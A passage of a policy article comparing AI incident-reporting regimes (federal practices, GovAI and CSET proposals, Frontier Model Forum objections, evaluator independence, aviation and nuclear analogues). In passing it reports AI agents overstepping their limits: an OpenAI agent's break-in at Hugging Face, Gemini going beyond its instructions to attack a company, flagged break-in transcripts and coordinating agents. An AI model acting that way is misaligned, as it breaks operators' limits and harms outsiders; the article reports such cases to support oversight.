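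The day after that meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains their main term, "control incident", as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

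This definition would plainly cover the Hugging Face break-in. Google's three cases are less clear, because Gemini had been instructed to attack a company and already had an open internet connection. Google could argue that Gemini misread its instructions but did not break through any control.

The practices also include preserving evidence, finding root causes and strengthening controls before restarting a system. A developer that followed them would do most of what a good investigator would want, but no agency can make it do so.

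### GovAI's proposals and the objections to them

GovAI, a think tank that studies AI policy, published seven recommendations in September. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Sufficiently serious cases would get an independent investigation. Developers would have to preserve specified data, and there would be more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever was running it. Governments would pilot a safe harbour, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. Developers would also have to plan how to fix failures, and someone would check that they had done so and share the lessons across the industry.

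Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in in California. An independent investigation might also have answered questions that METR and its partner Redwood Research could not. Mission Local reports that OpenAI let the two groups examine only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May, and that they agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

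CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents, combined with mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. Neither proposal has become law.

The Frontier Model Forum objects to broad reporting duties because they could bury serious incidents under trivial ones, and it would keep the sharing of near misses voluntary. Its members would have to do the reporting, so they have an interest in a narrow definition, but the worry is reasonable. Anthropic's first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and only four turned out to be the kind of incident the company was looking for. A law that made every flagged transcript reportable would have produced about 2.3 million reports for each real break-in.

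A law could instead require a report only when a model gets past a boundary that its developer meant to hold. Developers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September, but NASA received more than 2,500 reports from pilots and others in a single month of 1996. The burden therefore looks like a stronger reason to define reportable incidents carefully and pay for analysts than to exclude near misses altogether.

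The Forum also warns that reports can be unreliable if deadlines are set on the assumption that the developer already knows the cause. Anthropic's experience supports this, since the company later withdrew the central part of its July explanation. The EU's staged reports deal with the problem fairly well, because the developer alerts the regulator in the first report and can correct its account of the causes later.

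Liability is harder to solve because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as another developer. In November the Super Intelligence Force urged federal agencies to limit liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software company Emergent. If that is right, it helps only in part, because federal agencies cannot stop state attorneys general or private victims from suing. A safe harbour that did bind them could shield a company from people it had harmed. One compromise would be to follow NASA's system, whose immunity does not extend to accidents or crimes. The safe harbour could cover near misses but not break-ins that damage outsiders.

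Competition law affects who should share the lessons of an incident. An incident report can reveal that a company has paused training a model, so rivals can infer that its next product will be late. The Forum says it designed its agreement to comply with antitrust law, and limiting what members may do with the information probably helps. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also protects American companies from some antitrust claims when they exchange information about cyber threats, but it was close to expiring in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). It is also unclear how far the Act would cover a company describing its own model's misbehaviour. If a government agency removed the commercial details and sent out the lessons itself, rivals would have less need to speak to one another.

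### Who controls what evaluators publish

Outside evaluators already have inside access to several developers and could pass lessons between them. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what such evaluators make public, citing two people who knew about the talks (relayed in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Both companies had recently promised evaluators independence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them.

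The companies' argument is about trade secrets. An evaluator who works in a developer's offices may learn how it trains its models, and could take that knowledge to a competitor or publish it in a report. This is a real risk, and a company that expects to lose its secrets will also show evaluators less, so independent reports could contain little information.

A company with a veto can remove an embarrassing finding by calling it confidential. Readers would then have trouble telling a safe developer from one that had hidden its problems.

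Both companies dispute parts of the account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that firms new to its models at first need its approval for their reports. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It usually cuts confidential passages, and evaluators can disclose that the cuts were large. One source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

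OpenAI's arrangement is the better compromise if evaluators can also say what kind of material is missing. A reader who knows that a company cut two pages on its training methods can still trust the account of what went wrong.

The parties also discussed banning evaluators from working at two developers at once. A ban would protect secrets but remove people who could recognize a fault at one company because they had just seen it at another. INPO, by contrast, borrows inspectors from one plant to examine another.

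### How far aviation and nuclear power are a guide

AI developers might eventually get their own version of INPO. The director of national intelligence, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. But INPO's pressure failed at Peach Bottom until the NRC closed the plant, and a task force without statutory power could not do the same to an AI developer.

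*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) systematically compares AI with safety-critical industries, using nine cases to suggest how incident reporting might work in the United States. Such comparisons are useful for choosing among designs, but they have several weaknesses.

There are far fewer frontier AI developers than airlines. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, while the airlines' data-sharing programme had 46 scheduled carriers in 2018. If a report about hundreds of agents coordinating on a message board omitted OpenAI's name, everyone in the industry would still know whose agents they were. INPO's practice of naming plants only to members may therefore suit AI better than NASA's de-identified reports.

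AI models also change much faster than aircraft or reactors. INPO inspects a plant about every two years, and in that time a developer may release several generations of models. Anthropic's newer models were already much less willing than Mythos 5 to do severe harm in one of the company's tests. A lesson about checking a sandbox's internet connection should stay useful for longer than a lesson about one model's behaviour, which can go out of date in months.

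The AI industry has no agreed measure of safety. Airlines count accidents per departure, and nuclear operators count unplanned outages. AI developers had no common definition of an incident in July 2025, and the laws and federal practices since then use different definitions. Developers also do not routinely publish how many runs their incidents come from. If reports doubled in 2027, it could be because models had become more dangerous, developers had become more honest, or developers had run twice as many tests.

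The table leaves out the New York and Illinois laws, which have not yet started.

| Channel | Immunity for those who report | Independence | Removal of names | Required response | Circulation to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation reports | From fines and suspensions, for inadvertent violations | NASA runs it and has no power over pilots | Yes, people and airlines | None | Public database, bulletins and alerts |
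| INPO | None, but reports stay confidential | The industry owns it; the regulator backs it | No, members see plants' names | Yes, for the most serious reports, with inspections | All US nuclear operators |
| Frontier Model Forum | None known | Developers' own association | Not public | None known | Six members |
| SAFE (proposed) | None in the draft | No single vendor in control | Confidential reports; details undecided | None | Published tests and guidance |
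| Public incident databases | None | Nonprofit, in the main example | Usually no | None | Anyone |
| Developers' tests of each other's models | None | Low, since the testers are competitors | No | None | The tested rival, then the public |
| EU AI Act and code | None, but a report is no admission of wrongdoing | Regulator receives reports; developers investigate themselves | No | Developers must report corrective measures | Not routine |
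| California's SB 53 | None, but reports are exempt from public-records law | State office reviews reports | Only in the yearly summary | None specific to an incident | Only through the yearly summary |
| US federal process and practices | Reportedly under discussion | Government agencies, without statutory power over developers | Undecided | Voluntary root-cause analysis and repairs | None required |
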